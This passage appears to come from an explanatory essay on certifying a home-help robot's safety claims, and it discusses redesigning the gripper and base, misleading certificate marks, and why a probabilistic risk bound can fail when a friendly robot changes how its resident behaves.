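A claim is "supportable" if the company could collect convincing evidence for it, even if it hasn't done so yet. The company chose the 80% threshold in the fourth claim itself, and that threshold is acceptable only because the claim concerns harmless requests. An emergency stop would need a button and a performance level. Medical device law, which has its own approval process, might also apply to the third claim if regulators decide that the drawer does more than store tablets.

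The company can drop the ninth claim because no other claim depends on it. It can't drop the seventh or eighth, because the resident could be injured during the intended use if either is false. More testing might help, but changing the robot would be quicker. If the robot can pick up only cups with an electronic tag, the company needs to show that the gripper won't close on anything untagged and that nobody can easily put bleach in a tagged cup. It no longer needs to show that the robot recognises every harmful object.

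The eighth claim is harder because it concerns the resident's habits. The company could fit the base with a rigid rail and brakes that lock when someone pulls on the rail. Testers could hang weights on the rail to check that the robot doesn't slide or tip. The company would then make a claim about how the robot responds when the resident pulls on it, instead of claiming that she never will.

A certificate for the first two claims could also mislead buyers. A buyer who sees a safety mark on a friendly robot may assume that somebody has tested how it handles medicines. The company should state beside the mark which claims the certificate covers.

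### Could a certificate state a probability?

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose a different basis for approval. They argue that nobody can prove a household robot safe in every possible situation, because there are too many situations and the AI models are too complex. A developer should instead prove that the remaining risk is below a set threshold:

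average of f(s) over the distribution P(s) < θ

Here s is a scenario, such as one tea delivery, and P(s) describes how often each scenario occurs. The value of f(s) is 1 if the robot fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't, so its average across scenarios is the failure rate. The threshold θ is the highest acceptable rate. He et al. cite a threshold of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft.

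The proposal would let regulators compare two robots on the same scale and lower θ as the technology improved. It is also more honest than a certificate that calls a product "safe". *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023) had already suggested statistical guarantees as a tool for regulators, using robots that avoid pedestrians as its example. The paper notes that risk regulation works best for quantifiable problems. Collisions are easy to count, but careful observers may disagree about whether a robot was too deferential.

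He and colleagues are wary of relying only on methods such as control barrier functions, which need explicit assumptions about the robot's surroundings. If those assumptions are wrong, the proof may miss a rare danger, but assumptions cautious enough to cover everything may make the proven risk too high to be useful. The researchers would rather describe the surroundings as a probability distribution and draw test scenarios from it. The resulting proof still depends on the assumption that the robot will meet the same mixture of scenarios after it is sold.

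A designed personality can change that mixture, because it is meant to affect how people behave around the robot. Suppose that during testing the resident leans on the arm in 1 delivery out of 1,000, and 1 in 100 of those deliveries ends in a fall. Of the other deliveries, 1 in a million causes harm. The overall risk is about 11 in a million, and the company proves that it is below 20 in a million.

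After six months of friendly conversation, the resident trusts the arm and leans on it in 1 delivery out of 100. The risk is now about 101 in a million, five times the certified limit. The robot's software hasn't changed and the original proof contains no error, but the proof was based on different behavior by the resident.

A regulator could require a margin for such changes. If no scenario becomes more than r times as common after sale as it was in testing, the real risk can't exceed r × θ. To guarantee a risk of at most 20 in a million with an r of 10, the company would have to prove one of at most 2 in a million. Direct testing alone would require about 1.5 million deliveries without any harm. No margin covers a scenario that the tests never included, such as a great-grandchild riding on the robot's base.

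A probabilistic bound can still be useful, but these problems are a reason to treat it as a temporary permission that depends on conditions the company keeps checking. The home-help company could discover that conditions had changed without waiting for injuries. A force sensor in the arm could record how often the resident leans on it, and the company could visit her if she did so more often than in the tests.
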